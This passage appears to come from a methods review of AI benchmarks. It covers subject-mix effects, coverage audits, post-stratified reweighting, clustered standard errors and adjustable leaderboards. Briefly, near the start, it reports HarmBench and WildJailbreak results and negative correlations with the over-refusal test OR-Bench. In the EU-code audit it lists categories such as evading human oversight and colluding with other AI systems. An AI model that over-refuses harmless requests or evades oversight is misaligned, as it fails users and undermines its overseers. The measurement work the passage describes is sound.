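The mix also matters within a single benchmark. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards, along with harmless requests that test whether it refuses too much. Ai2 found that scores on the harmful requests moved with the safety dimension, while scores on the harmless ones moved with reasoning. HarmBench, another test of whether models comply with harmful requests, has direct requests, requests that come with background material, and requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Scores on the first two types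 moved with the safety dimension, but scores on the copyright requests were much less closely tied to it.

In a separate audit of HarmBench, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) held out a fifth of 81 models' answers and predicted them with different item response models. The best version with a single ability gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%, compared with 77% for a version with a separate ability for each type of question. The abilities for direct requests and requests with background correlated at 0.79. Copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing lyrics depends on what a model has memorised as well as on what it will refuse.

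Copyright questions make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a model that refuses every dangerous request but reproduces any copyrighted text would score about 75%. The mix also affects comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse, and found 13 questions on which the two companies' models behaved differently. When they matched models separately for each type of question, only one of those differences remained. They caution that the finer matching could also hide real differences.

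Models' scores on different subjects in a knowledge test usually correlate positively, but their scores on some safety tests correlate negatively. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight safety benchmarks. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained only 47% of the variation in estimated abilities, while three explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness in refusing requests. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlation of about −0.7).

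When scores on two types of request are negatively correlated, the mix can easily determine which model looks safer. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers 50% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 75% and answers 90%. The strict model gets the higher average only if harmful requests make up more than two thirds of the test.

### Models trained on a narrow set of topics

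A correlation between subject scores across past models needn't hold for a model built differently. At a school where everyone studies the same subjects, good marks in maths may predict good marks in history, but the prediction could fail badly for a pupil who has spent three years on maths alone.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, except for a model whose developer worked on only a few topics. Its gains would spread to other subjects only in the deep world.

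There are past examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, which were trained to predict ordinary web text, outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness dimension as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but training on that data could also improve other skills.

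Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that the general factor weakened as developers began specialising in reasoning. On four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. But there were only eight models in the first group and four in the second, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. The newer models also scored close to the maximum on some of the tests, so the remaining differences between them there are mostly noise, which weakens the correlations. Zhu's larger sample from July 2026 still had a dominant first component.

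The subject mix matters most if training a model in one subject doesn't improve it in others. A model that improved by 20 points in maths and nowhere else would gain about 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where maths makes up 41% of the questions, but only 2.5 points if all eight subject groups counted equally. Someone who relied on past correlations between subjects would wrongly read the 8-point gain as a sign of progress in chemistry and law.

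Epoch AI proposes testing the two explanations with a benchmark of an unusual skill that models haven't trained on, to see whether its scores still follow general capability. This is difficult because developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell which skills a model hasn't trained on.

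## Coverage audits of what benchmarks contain and omit

Outsiders can usually read a benchmark's questions and work out how much a gain in one subject could move the score, even without knowing what a model trained on. A coverage audit sorts a benchmark's items into categories and compares the result with what the benchmark claims or ought to cover. Readers often can't get this information any other way. Eriksson and colleagues found it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark dataset was made. They also expect benchmarks to help regulators decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks" under the EU's AI Act, so a gap in coverage could have legal consequences.

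### How an audit works

The auditor chooses a set of categories, such as school subjects, occupations or types of risk, and labels every item with one or more of them. In educational testing, subject experts do the labelling. AI benchmarks can contain hundreds of thousands of items, so auditors usually have a language model label them and ask people to check a sample. The auditor then counts the labels to get each category's share and compares the shares with a standard, which can be the benchmark's own description, another benchmark, or something outside AI such as employment statistics.

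Labelling errors distort small categories most. Suppose a category's true share of the items is $w$. The labeller finds a fraction $s$ of the items that belong to it and wrongly adds a fraction $f$ of all the others. The audit will then report a share of

$$\hat{w} = s\,w + f\,(1-w) .$$

If $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 2%, a category with a true share of 40% appears to have 37%, which is close enough for most purposes. A category with a true share of 1% appears to have 2.9%, almost three times its true share. Such errors tend to make a benchmark look more balanced than it is. An auditor who knows $s$ and $f$ can correct for them, but measuring them for a rare category takes a lot of human labelling, because a random sample of 600 items will probably contain none from a category that makes up 0.1% of the benchmark.

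### Advertised subjects and actual ones

The largest audit by subject covers BenchHub, the collection of 54 benchmarks also used in the resampling experiment on subject mixes. BenchHub contains 839,000 items in ten languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* describes each item by six attributes. Three apply to the whole benchmark the item came from: the task, the answer format and whether the model needs tools. The other three apply to the item itself: its subject, the skill it requires and whether it depends on a particular culture. The six broad subjects divide into 64 narrower ones, and an item can have several.

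A small language model, fine-tuned for the task, labelled the items. On 307 items that already had category labels, it got the subject right 87.1% of the time, the skill 96.7% and cultural specificity 98.6%. The subject check was lenient, because it counted an answer as right if the model's labels included the original subject, even alongside wrong ones. The researchers also ran a harder check on about 230 items with several subject labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. The model scored 0.835 on broad subjects and 0.754 on narrow ones. Its errors were systematic. In English, for example, it often missed the life sciences and overused "daily life".

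One researcher listed each benchmark's advertised subjects from its summary and documentation. A second researcher did the same and agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks. By these lists, 65.1% of the English items fall outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. For example, ToolBench, a test of whether models can use software tools, includes questions about which players were on past basketball teams. NQ-open, a general question-answering test, includes questions about Indian currency and Chinese spice powder.

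Labelling errors probably don't explain this result, because adding errors to 30% of the labels raised the figure only from 65.1% to about 69%. The figure depends more on what counts as advertised. A test of tool use needs some subject matter, for example, and a question on basketball may suit it perfectly well. The figure is also an average over items, so the benchmarks with the most items largely determine it. It is good evidence that benchmark names are a poor guide to the subjects covered, but much weaker evidence that those subjects are wrong for the benchmarks' purposes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* treats the unadvertised material mainly as an opportunity, since someone who needs questions on a neglected subject may find them in existing tests.

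General-purpose benchmarks also differ from one another. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU and MixEval, but not of Chatbot Arena. Fewer than 0.3% of MixEval's items call for a value judgement. Benchmarks in different languages differ even more. KMMLU, the Korean counterpart of MMLU, is 76.1% science and technology. A model that got 60% of science and technology questions and 80% of all others right in both languages would score about 65% with KMMLU's mix and more than 70% with MMLU's. A reader could easily conclude that the model is worse at Korean.

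The finding about KMMLU is fairly secure, because the largest subject in each of the seven benchmarks compared stayed the same even with errors in 30% of the labels. The errors made the subject shares more even, as the formula for $\hat{w}$ predicts. Random errors in 30% of the labels also reduced the share of model pairs that changed order between the science questions and the art and sports questions, from 29.5% to 15.6%. An audit with a poor labeller can therefore make both the benchmark and the models look more uniform than they are.

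### Categories taken from inside a model

An audit can only find categories that are on its list. For instance, an audit by subject would miss the arithmetic in the reading test ANLI. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) use concepts that a language model has already learned, so they don't have to choose a list.

When a language model reads text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks these numbers down into features. There are tens of thousands of features, only a few are active at a time, and each tends to respond to one concept. Another language model writes a short description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it. To audit a benchmark, the researchers run its items through the model and record how strongly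 each feature responds, averaged over the words of each item so that long items don't count for more. If $A_c$ is the total response of feature $c$ over all items and $K$ is the number of features, then

$$\text{coverage}_c = \frac{A_c}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} A_j} .$$

A coverage of 1 means the concept is as active as the average concept in that benchmark. The method averages each concept's coverage across a set of benchmarks, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one.

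Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, maths, reasoning and social bias, using Llama 3.1 8B. A few concepts had very high coverage and most had little. The ten most covered concepts included English Premier League football, "especially about Manchester teams", and a marker for the start of a new conversation. Concepts near the bottom included an assistant keeping professional boundaries when someone asks it to role-play. The benchmarks entirely lacked 314 concepts (about 1% of the total), including regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining its own limitations.

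Some concepts are far more common than others in any collection of text, so the skew alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. The formula compares each concept with the average one, which makes equal coverage the implicit standard, but hardly anyone wants a test to cover Manchester football as much as addition. Some gaps also come from the format. An assistant normally explains its limitations in a reply, so a feature for this would rarely activate on a test question.

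The method is more useful for finding gaps that matter to a specific benchmark. Nine of the ten benchmarks lacked at least 30% of the concepts, but a maths test doesn't need most of them. Bohacek and colleagues therefore asked another language model which of the missing concepts each benchmark ought to include. Social IQA, a test about everyday social situations, didn't cover instructions about how someone should behave. In a separate analysis of SWE-bench, compilers and computer security were among the least covered concepts. This is easy to verify because none of the benchmark's 12 code repositories is a compiler or a security project.

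The same kind of analysis found that MMLU doesn't cover the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. A text search of the questions would be a sensible check, since a feature can stay inactive even when its topic is present, and the automatic descriptions of features can be wrong. The scores barely changed when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the items. When they used features from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, they found similar themes but not the same individual concepts. A concept that the model never learned can't appear in the results. The method is probably best for suggesting gaps that a person can confirm by reading the items.

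### Comparing agent benchmarks with the labour market

An outside standard is a firmer basis for comparison in an audit than an average concept. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used the US labour market as the standard in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They collected 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They matched the tasks to 23 job families and 41 work activities, such as "getting information", from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. GPT-5 assigned the labels, and human checkers agreed with about 90% of a sample.

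Many of the tasks are nearly identical, so the researchers labelled only 10,288. They kept drawing tasks from each benchmark until further tasks added no new categories. Three benchmarks contain 68% of all the tasks but supply only 14% of the labelled ones, so the shares describe the typical agent benchmark better than the typical task.

Computer and mathematical work, including programming, dominates the labelled tasks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the tasks, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%. People in these fields do most of their work tasks digitally (88% in management, 71% in architecture and engineering, and 70% in law), so a lack of computer-based work doesn't explain the low shares. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to describe and to check automatically. The same preference seems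 to have shaped the mix of Humanity's Last Exam. The labelled tasks also concentrate on two work activities, getting information and working with computers, which together account for about 5.5% of employment when each job is weighted by how important these activities are to it. Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people.

A benchmark's size is a poor guide to its coverage. The table shows how many job families and work activities are represented in each of four benchmarks, calculated from the published percentages. GDPval contains professional tasks from many occupations, Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and WebShop simulates online shopping.

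| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families (of 23) | Work activities (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench | 232 | 9 | 12 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
| WebShop | 12,251 | 2 | 5 |

Together, the 43 benchmarks include tasks from 13 of the 23 job families. A single task is enough for a job family to count, so this figure doesn't measure how well a benchmark covers each family.

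Employment is a debatable standard for judging the mix of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues point out that better programming agents can speed up work in many other fields. Weighting jobs by total pay instead of headcount gives management a larger share. Someone who only wants an agent to write software may find the present mix about right. Still, the audit shows that an average over these benchmarks would be a poor estimate of how much of the economy's work agents can do. This holds whether jobs are weighted by headcount or pay, since law and management make up a substantial share of the economy but only a tiny share of the benchmarks.

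A few benchmark builders now publish this kind of comparison. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how many of each occupation's relevant O\*NET activities its questions cover. The 114 questions for economists, on which models score 0.88, cover two of ten activities, and the 117 for purchasing coordinators cover one of ten. A reader who saw only the scores and the number of questions would probably assume much broader coverage.

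### Questions about the EU's list of risks

Audits can also take their categories from regulators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, lists capabilities and behavioural tendencies that developers should consider when they assess systemic risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 13 of these capabilities and nine tendencies. Five of the benchmarks are tests that large developers commonly report, and the sixth is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

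| Category in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication, self-improvement or self-modification | 0 |
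| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The five zeros are believable because these six benchmarks consist mostly of exam and quiz questions. But the human check adds little support. If a category has only 17 questions in the whole collection, a sample of 597 would contain 0.05 of them on average, so the check couldn't show how well the labeller recognises such questions.

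The zeros also apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and maths tests. Agent benchmarks such as RE-Bench do measure AI research. The researchers acknowledge that companies run other tests, often confidentially, and argue that regulators need public, standardised evidence. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns what developers publish rather than what anyone has tested.

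The large numbers in the table are less trustworthy than the zeros. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU questions, because the audit treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. The audit also lists 115,700 questions for MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions. The rest are probably training questions included in the download. If the audit counted only MMLU's test questions, and their labels had the same proportions, hallucination would drop to about 29,000 questions and discriminatory bias would become the largest category, with about 55,000.

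Prandi and colleagues also report averages that give each benchmark equal weight, so that MMLU can't dominate, but a single benchmark can still distort these averages. On average, 12.35% of a benchmark's questions appear to test a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. That figure comes entirely from HLE, where the labeller gave this label to 1,852 of 2,500 questions. About 1,025 HLE questions are maths problems, so at least 350 of those must have received the label. The labeller also assigned hallucination to exactly 1,852 HLE questions and unreliability to 1,855, which suggests that it attached all three labels to the same questions almost automatically. The result looks like a labelling error, although Prandi and colleagues present it as a strength of HLE. The human check included only 30 HLE questions.

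The choice of categories matters even more when auditors combine them. The EU code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies contribute to which risk, so Prandi and colleagues made their own list. They counted hallucination and bias questions towards "harmful manipulation", so an MMLU question about ancient history can count as evidence about manipulation. As a result, manipulation appears to have 88.2% coverage, compared with 0.4% for "loss of control". Counting only the 642 questions labelled as testing persuasion or deception would reduce the coverage of manipulation to 0.3%.

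### Countries and languages

Coverage audits examined regional skew early on. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28% of MMLU questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western. Of the region labels, 64.5% were North America and 20.4% Europe. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% require knowledge of the United States. This mix may suit an American university, but translating the test doesn't adapt it to other countries, because a Korean or Swahili version would still contain questions about American law and history.

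Counting countries can also hide a skew. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examines SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its figures imply that 362 of these (8.4%) concern countries in the Global South. But 117 of the 362 ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and Zahra and colleagues traced them to a single contributor. An audit by country would count these questions as evidence of broad coverage. A model that memorised a list of founding dates could gain up to 2.7 percentage points on SimpleQA.

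The same study shows how much an audit's findings can depend on the auditors' definitions. Zahra and colleagues scored each question from 0 to 2 on six kinds of cultural narrowness and concluded that every SimpleQA question requires evidence from English-language archives. However, all the questions got a 1 on that scale, which the scoring guide defines as mainly English sources with alternatives available. Founding dates of Colombian towns presumably appear in Spanish sources too. The researchers note that a different scoring guide would have produced different findings. The count of Colombian questions is much stronger evidence, because anyone can repeat it without accepting the scoring guide.

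They also found that 76.3% of 600 sampled Chatbot Arena conversations were in English, whereas an estimated 25.9% of internet users are English speakers. This comparison probably overstates how unrepresentative the users are, since many people write to chatbots in a second language. But the sample does show that votes on the site mostly reflect how well models answer in English.

### What a count of items leaves out

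Questions with the same label can differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. Prandi and colleagues consider TruthfulQA's 738 hallucination questions, which target common misconceptions, much better than MMLU's, but MMLU has 120 times as many. More than 96% of the 56,249 questions on bias come from BBQ, and in Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis, BBQ scores were closely tied to reasoning ability. The benchmarks may therefore contain much less evidence about bias than the number of questions suggests.

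Labels also don't show whether a task is realistic. Wang and colleagues warn that many benchmark tasks simplify real work and leave out its context. In their data, 27% of tasks require only one work activity, and only 8.5% involve more than three job families. A task labelled "management" might consist of summarizing a meeting, a small part of what managers do.

Question difficulty can also mislead auditors who use categories to find a model's weaknesses. Bohacek and colleagues note that a model may do badly on a concept only because the concept appears in the hardest questions. A low score on "regulatory compliance" could mean that the model knows little about regulation or that the few questions mentioning it are unusually complicated.

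Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers can't settle such questions without each model's result on each item, which developers seldom publish. Educational testers check whether people who get a new item right also do well on the rest of the test. If they don't, the answer key may be wrong or the item may measure something else. Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public collection of item-level results, so that others can run these checks on AI benchmarks.

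Item-level results can also show how many of the questions that distinguish two models come from each subject. Suppose a test has 500 law questions and 500 maths questions, and two models get different results on 150 of the law questions but only 50 of the maths questions. An audit by subject would report an even split, although law supplies three quarters of the questions that distinguish the models.

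## Reweighting and reporting scores by subject

When a benchmark's items are labelled by subject, anyone who knows a model's accuracy in each subject can calculate what it would have scored with a different mix of subjects. Pollsters make a similar correction, called post-stratification, when pensioners are overrepresented in a survey. They weight each age group by its share of the population instead of its share of the replies.

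Let $W_k$ be the share of subdomain $k$ in the target distribution (its share of the benchmark is still $w_k$), and let $n_k$ be its number of items. The post-stratified score and its variance are

$$S_W = \sum_k W_k\,p_k , \qquad \operatorname{Var}(S_W) = \sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k} .$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance. The fraction comes from applying Miller's formula for the standard error of a proportion to each subdomain separately.

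Suppose a test has 450 items in one subdomain and 50 in another. A model answers 80% of the first group and 50% of the second correctly, so its raw score is 77%. The formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points when the weights are the subdomains' shares of the test, 90% and 10%. A reader who cares equally about the two subdomains sets both weights to 50% and gets a score of 65%, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

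For this reader the raw score was 12 points too high, which is far more than either standard error. But removing the skew doubles the error, because half the weight now rests on only 50 items. These contribute 93% of the variance, so adding items helps only if they go into the smaller subdomain:

| Items in the larger subdomain | Items in the smaller subdomain | Standard error at equal weights (points) |
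|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 3.7 |
| 650 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 450 | 250 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 250 | 2.0 |

Reweighting isn't always worth the loss of precision. If the model had scored 78% in the smaller subdomain, the raw score would be only 0.8 points too high, but reweighting would still raise the standard error from 1.8 to 3.1 points. The raw score would then usually be more accurate than the reweighted one.

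### What reweighting can't repair

Reweighting cannot make up for a subdomain with no questions. Suppose a fifth of the target distribution is pharmacology, the test has no pharmacology questions, and the model averages 65% on the rest. Its accuracy over the whole target could be anywhere from 52% to 72%. Leaving pharmacology out and rescaling the other weights gives 65%, but this assumes the model would also score 65% on pharmacology.

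Subdomains with only a few items are almost as bad, and the variance formula can hide the problem. If a model gets all three questions in a category right, $p_k(1-p_k)$ is zero, so the formula adds no uncertainty for that category. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. They also simulated test results for models with a known true accuracy. On tests of 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

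Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval, which were much more reliable on small tests. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After three right answers out of three, it gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 99%, which reflects the uncertainty of a three-question test much better.

Post-stratification also doesn't change which items are in each subdomain. Giving chemistry more weight in GPQA would give more weight to organic chemistry too, since it makes up about two thirds of the chemistry questions. Correcting that would require weighting each branch of chemistry separately, and each branch would have fewer items than chemistry as a whole.

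Reweighting can also use groups based on difficulty instead of subject. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tests models on benchmark questions rewritten in different writing styles. Some rewrites fail a check against the original and are removed. Because failure depends on a question's difficulty, the remaining set may contain too many easy questions. The study therefore groups questions by the average accuracy of all the models and gives each group the share it had in the original benchmark.

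### Related items count for less

The variance formula assumes that every item provides separate evidence. But several items often come from one source, such as a passage in a reading test, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. On a large test they are approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2} , \qquad D_c = \sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar{s}) .$$

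Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $n$ is the number of items. For each cluster $c$, $D_c$ is the sum of the differences between the model's item scores and $\bar{s}$. These differences partly cancel if the items in a cluster are unrelated, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the model always gets the items in a cluster all right or all wrong, the differences add up, and each cluster counts as a single item.

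When items come in clusters of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between items in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. Suppose that in the example above, the 50 items in the smaller subdomain come from ten sources with five items each, and that $\rho$ is 0.5. The factor is then 3, so the 50 items give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The standard error of the reweighted score rises from 3.7 to 6.2 points, even if the other 450 items are unrelated.

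The effect can be large on real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller calculated clustered errors for Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The error almost doubled on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in several languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues warn that even clustered errors are too small when a test has few items.

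*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017), a paper on economic data, argues that whether to cluster by a given group depends on how researchers sampled the data, not just on whether results within the group are correlated. By this reasoning, someone who wants to know how well a model handles the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified doesn't need to cluster by repository, because all 12 are in the test. They would need to cluster if they treated the repositories as a sample of all Python projects, and they would have only 12 clusters to work with.

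*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares these choices on the SWE-bench family. It estimates how much luck inflates the top model's score on a leaderboard and how many models belong in the top tier. For SWE-bench Verified, every method gave a correction of 1.1 to 1.2 points to the top score. But the top tier had 13 models when the study resampled individual tasks, 12 when it resampled within repositories, and only 4 when it varied the weight of whole repositories. The drop to 4 is surprising, because clustering normally adds uncertainty, which should make models harder to separate and the top tier larger. The estimate may be unreliable because the benchmark has only 12 repositories, one of which supplies nearly half the tasks. On the multilingual version, which has 41 repositories, the three methods gave top tiers of 9, 8 and 7 models.

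### Balancing the items instead of the weights

Builders can avoid the loss of precision by following a test blueprint and collecting items in the target proportions from the start. But they need to know the target in advance, and the test will still be skewed for readers who need different proportions. As a compromise, builders can set a minimum number of items for every subdomain. With 100 independent items, the standard error of a subdomain's score is at most five percentage points, so readers can apply their own weights without relying on a handful of questions.

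Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately and reporting the uncertainty of each main score. In their review, 61.2% of benchmarks defined what they measured as a combination of abilities, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Another approach is to choose questions from an existing benchmark that cover its range of content, without using subject labels. In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) worry that a test with many similar chemistry questions gives chemistry too much weight. They represent each question's meaning as a list of numbers and try to choose a varied subset without near-duplicates. They tested many versions of the method on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks, using results from 66 models.

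Rankings on the subsets had an average correlation of about 0.97 with rankings on the full benchmarks. The lowest correlation was 0.92, for IFEval, a test of following instructions. These high correlations could mean that the duplicates hardly mattered or that the selection hardly changed the mix. The paper's definitions are also inconsistent about whether the chosen questions are far apart in meaning or close together, so its results are weak evidence about removing duplicates.

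Even if such a method worked as intended, its goal would be debatable. Spreading questions evenly over the meanings in a benchmark gives a rare topic as much weight as a common one, which few readers want. Similar wording is also an imperfect sign that two questions test the same skill. In the 2024 experiment on ANLI, similarity between texts didn't predict which items models failed together.

### Profiles and ranges

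The simplest way to serve readers who care about different mixes of subjects is to publish the model's score in each subject, with the number of items behind each score. Readers can then apply their own weights.

But long profiles are noisy. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject. By chance alone, its highest subject score would probably be about 89% and its lowest about 71%. A reader could easily mistake that 18-point gap for a real difference in ability.

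A shorter alternative is to show how the result changes over a range of plausible weights. In the BenchHub experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B had a small lead over Qwen3-30B when all six subjects counted equally. If technology's share of the test varies from 10% to 30% and the other subjects split the rest equally, the result ranges from a 1.9-point lead for Qwen3-Next-80B to a 0.6-point lead for Qwen3-30B. Without a more precise target, a reader can't conclude that either model is clearly better.

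Some benchmark builders already publish checks of this kind. *DashArena* (2026), which tests how well models build interactive data dashboards, recalculates its ranking with one topic removed at a time. No model moves more than two places, and at most about 7% of pairs of models change order. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) combines several measurements of how models adapt their style of writing. When it changes the weights, the same four models stay at the top and the same two at the bottom, but the order of the first three changes. The study describes that order as an artefact of the weights. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) replaces its weights with equal and random ones and finds only minor changes in the middle of the ranking.

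These checks take little space and show readers which parts of a ranking they can rely on. Their results depend on which changes the builders tried. Removing one topic at a time tests whether a single topic decides the ranking, but not how the ranking would change if several related topics were given more weight.

### Weights for a particular use

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* ranks models for five hypothetical uses, applying stated weights to each. The table compares the top model for each use with the top model when BenchHub's subjects were balanced in the same language.

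| Intended use | Items and weights | First for this use | First with balanced subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal chatbot (English) | Law, reasoning and free-form answers, a third each | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
| Science and technology (English) | All items on these subjects | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
| Guide to traditional art (Korean) | Architecture, sculpture and painting, balanced | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
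| Maths teaching (Korean) | Maths and statistics 60%, Korea-specific items 30%, education 10% | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
| Counselling (Korean) | Psychology 50%, social intelligence 30%, work, family and daily life 20% | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B |

The top model changes in two of the five cases. One of the other results is puzzling, because no weighting of science and technology should put Qwen3-Next-80B first when Qwen3-30B scored higher in both subjects in the main results.

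In the legal chatbot example, the winner depends on the exact weights. Qwen3-30B scored 63.8% on law questions, compared with 66.8% for Qwen3-Next-80B, the model it displaced. It won because it was six points better on reasoning questions, which could be about any subject, including maths. Judging by the published scores, Qwen3-Next-80B would have kept its lead if law had made up about half of the test instead of a third. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* doesn't derive the equal thirds from what users ask a legal chatbot, so a law firm should treat them as an illustration.

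### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

Some leaderboards let users set the weights themselves. Dynaboard, an early example from 2021, let users weight measures such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes on 53 models to build a leaderboard that lets users weight topics. They sorted the questions into 53 categories, which users can select, leave out or weight more heavily. Users can also read example questions from each category.

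About 30% of the questions were about programming or AI. More than 1,000 were greetings, and users picked a winner for 79% of them, even though the replies were often nearly identical. Model rankings in some categories closely followed the overall ranking, but the data processing ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with it. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The Chinese model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in maths.

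Ten people who had experience developing or evaluating AI used the tool to choose a model for a particular task. Several found that a broad category that sounded right contained questions they didn't need. One saw that a Kimi model had won every comparison in a maths education category but ignored the result because the sample was so small. Less experienced users might miss this kind of problem more often.

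Reweighting also doesn't change what each item measures. When two AI graders judged that only one of two answers to a maths question was correct, voters chose that answer just 74% of the time. Giving maths more weight on this leaderboard therefore gives more weight to which maths answers voters prefer, which isn't the same as accuracy.

### Who chooses the weights

An ordinary item average already weights subjects by their share of the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, maths has a weight of 41%, largely because of what contributors happened to submit. Reweighting requires somebody to choose a target instead, and people will disagree about it, but stating the target lets readers dispute the choice.

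Users can also base the weights on evidence. A company could count the questions its staff ask in each subject, then give more weight to subjects where mistakes are expensive. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which rates models for financial work on seven qualities, lists five ways to derive weights. The most rigorous is to record when human reviewers accept or reject a model's work, then estimate how strongly each quality affects their decisions. This takes a lot of data, and the weights would reflect what reviewers notice, which may not include every serious error.

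Cherry-picking is a more serious problem. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases, and a company selling a model has an even stronger motive to do so. In the BenchHub results, narrower subjects would give it more freedom. With the six broad subjects, only two of the 15 models could come first, whatever the weights, because Qwen3-Next-80B beats 13 of the other 14 in every subject. With the narrower subjects, at least nine models each lead in one or more. Gemma 3 12B, for example, comes first on festivals, apparently with 13 of 16 answers right, compared with 12 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

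Narrow subject categories need more protection against cherry-picking than broad ones. The best protection is to publish the weights before testing the models. A developer who reports a score with special weights can also report one with a standard mix, so that readers can see how much the special weights changed the score. *CM-LRS* similarly uses equal weights for its headline scores and adjusted weights for particular uses.

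### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Readers can only check or change the weights if they have enough information about the benchmark. In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed a general rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to report:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- which details the tests require without the task mentioning them
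- what the builders did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

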